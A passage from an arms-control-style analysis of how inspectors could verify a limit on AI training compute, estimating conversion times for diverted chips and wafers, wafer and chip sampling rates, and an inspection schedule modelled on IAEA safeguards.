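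### Conversion times for chips

No agency appears to have published conversion times for chips. The durations below are assumptions for a diversion of about 1,000 accelerators, and an inspectorate would have to replace them with measured values. Like the times in the IAEA's table, they apply to a cheat who has already prepared everything else, including a powered building, a packaging line, a supply of memory and a hidden fab.

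| Diverted item | Next step | Time for that step | Total time to a running cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Install and connect them | 7–30 days | 7–30 days |
| Bare working dies | Package them with memory and test them | 30–60 days | 37–90 days |
| Half-printed wafers | Finish the remaining layers | 35–53 days | 72–143 days |
| Blank wafers and scanner time | Print all the layers | 70–105 days | 107–195 days |
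| One EUV scanner | Reinstall it and reach volume production | 180–365 days | 287–560 days |

The times for wafers are based on the 70 masks Jones counts for a 5 nm-class chip made with EUV. If the fab needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask, including etching and deposition, a wafer takes 70 to 105 days. A nearly finished wafer needs hardly more time than bare dies, so inspectors should give it the same deadline.

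Assuming that hidden facilities exist is harsher on chipmakers than on nuclear operators, because a chip fab is harder to build than a small reprocessing plant. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which estimated that such a plant could be running four to six months after construction began and produce 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. Patel estimates that a new chip fab takes two to three years to build. It also needs scanners, which are much harder to obtain than chemical equipment.

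The parties could therefore relax the deadlines for scanners and half-printed wafers once inspectors had matched every EUV scanner to a known site and looked for hidden DUV fabs. The IAEA's 2001 rules similarly allow longer timeliness goals in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The building may take longer to prepare than any other part of a large cluster. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, 96,200 H100s would draw about 135 megawatts. In March 2026 Patel said that part of Google's spending that year went to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and to data centers for 2027. But a state could take over a data center that already has power, so inspectors shouldn't count on this delay. For the larger threshold, the calculations below assume 30 days for installation instead of 7.

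### Should training time count?

Training adds another month if the cheater uses exactly the threshold number of chips. Counting that month would extend the shortest deadline for finished accelerators from 7 days to 37.

There is a reasonable case for counting the training run. The agreement forbids it, and inspectors who find the cluster halfway through the run can still have the cluster shut down. A nuclear inspector who arrives after the metal parts are finished has much less time to prevent a bomb.

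But the cheater chooses how long training takes. With twice as many chips, training would finish in about two weeks, and the chips could then train other models or run existing ones. Small clusters are also hard to find once the chips have left the fab, so a deadline that relied on finding the cluster would fail at the lower threshold. The IAEA's own conversion time ends before the state has assembled a bomb.

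It is better to leave training time out of the detection goal, because the parties could then use that time to respond. This might answer part of Cochran's complaint that nuclear deadlines leave no time for diplomacy.

### Hours to print, months to use

A schedule based on conversion time would have people visiting every few weeks or months. A schedule based on production time would follow the principle that nobody should be able to divert a significant quantity between visits. For chips, the two differ enormously:

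| Time needed for one threshold amount | 962 accelerators | 96,200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| EUV time on one reference scanner | 4.5 hours | 19 days |
| EUV time on all 20 scanners of the example fab | 14 minutes | 23 hours |
| EUV time hidden in the 1% of passes inspectors can't confirm | 23 hours | Just over 3 months |
| Shortest time from blank wafer to running cluster | 107 days | 130 days |

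The last row treats the whole amount as one batch and leaves out the time needed to accumulate it. Under the production rule, inspectors would have to return to the fab every 14 minutes to enforce the lower threshold. Visits that frequent are impossible. They are also unnecessary, because each wafer stays in the building for at least 70 days.

Miller estimates that a centrifuge plant reaches full production within hours of a change, so inspectors get no such delay there. For a fab, *A*/*r* in the formula *t* = *A*/*r* + *c* covers only the scanner's share of the work, and *c* has to include the weeks that every wafer spends at other machines. If inspectors count the wafers every two months, they will be in the fab at least once while any undeclared batch is there.

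However, a cheat who hides production in the unconfirmed 1 percent would keep producing during the conversion time, starting another 962 accelerators' worth of wafers every 23 hours. By day 107, when the first cluster could start running, about 110 more batches would be in the fab, at the packaging plant or on their way to a data center. Inspectors who arrived then could still seize most of those batches but would be too late to stop the first training run.

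Based on production time, scanner logs and mask readers have to record continuously, because a fab could produce a whole threshold amount during a gap of a few hours. Conversion time determines how soon a person has to check those records and count the wafers.

### Sampling wafers and sampling chips

Inspectors who visit while falsely declared wafers are in the fab may still miss them. The example fab finishes 66,200 wafers a month and each takes 70 days to process, so about 152,000 are in the fab at once. If the operator again declares all of them as phone processors and 22 are falsely declared, inspectors would have to examine about 15,000 wafers in a single visit to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 22. If 2,180 are falsely declared, they would have to examine only about 160. A team that examined 1,000 wafers would have a 13 percent chance of detecting the smaller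 batch and would almost certainly detect the larger one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential design for verifying limits on training, proposed sampling chips in data centers instead. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of how they trained it. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a permitted run. A single unexplained snapshot would expose a forbidden run.

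The formula for sampling wafers also works here. Suppose a state has a million registered accelerators (an invented figure) and uses 962 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to examine about 2,400 accelerators for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 962. If the run used 96,200, they would need to examine only 23.

Shavit's scheme also eases the timing problem because snapshots remain on the chip after a training run. Inspectors don't have to arrive during training, as long as the chip keeps its snapshots until the next inspection. Fab inspections don't have this flexibility, because the evidence leaves with the wafers.

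But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Shavit therefore included monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. A chip diverted from a fab would never be registered, so inspectors would miss it however many registered chips they examined. Sampling in data centers would let inspectors visit those sites less often, but it would not justify longer intervals between inspections at the fab.

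### A schedule for each threshold

The following schedule uses the shortest assumed conversion times, rounded to convenient intervals. This is stricter than the IAEA's practice of setting goals at or above the longest time in the range.

| Check | Threshold of 962 accelerators | Threshold of 96,200 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators in storage | Weekly | Monthly |
| Dies at packaging plants | Monthly | Every two months |
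| Wafers in the fab, including scrap and tests | Monthly | Every two months |
| Unannounced fab visits by daily lottery | 12 a year on average | 6 a year on average |
| Scanner logs and mask readers | Continuous, with a status signal every six hours | Continuous, with a review at each visit |
| EUV scanners, by serial number | Every six months | Every six months |
| Full inventory | Yearly | Yearly |

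The interval for scanners is the same in both columns, six months, because a single scanner can print either threshold amount in less than a month. Six months is well under the 287 days a cheat would need to get a cluster running with a stolen scanner. Inspectors would probably notice a missing scanner sooner, on one of their other visits.

Twelve unannounced visits a year, on days chosen by lottery, give a 90 percent chance that inspectors will be in the fab at least once during a wafer's 70 days there, and six give a 69 percent chance. The scheduled counts already guarantee one visit in that time. The unannounced visits are meant to stop the operator from preparing for the counts, for instance by moving wafers out for a day.

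This number of inspections would be normal by nuclear standards. Enrichment plants with scheduled monthly inspections receive 16 to 26 visits a year in total, counting the 4 to 14 unannounced visits that Durst and colleagues report. The lower chip threshold would require 24 visits a year to the fab and the higher one 12, not counting the yearly inventory. Durst and colleagues report that a yearly inventory at an enrichment plant can take ten inspectors five days.

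The main difficulty with the lower threshold is the work inspectors would do on each visit. They can't examine enough wafers by hand, so they would depend on the mask readers and carrier tracking, and would spend much of their time checking that nobody had tampered with either. The weekly check of finished accelerators would also have to be largely automatic. Sealed storage with cameras and serial-number readers could handle most of it, and inspectors would come in person when a seal broke or a count didn't match. At the higher threshold, a small team could do nearly all the work by hand.
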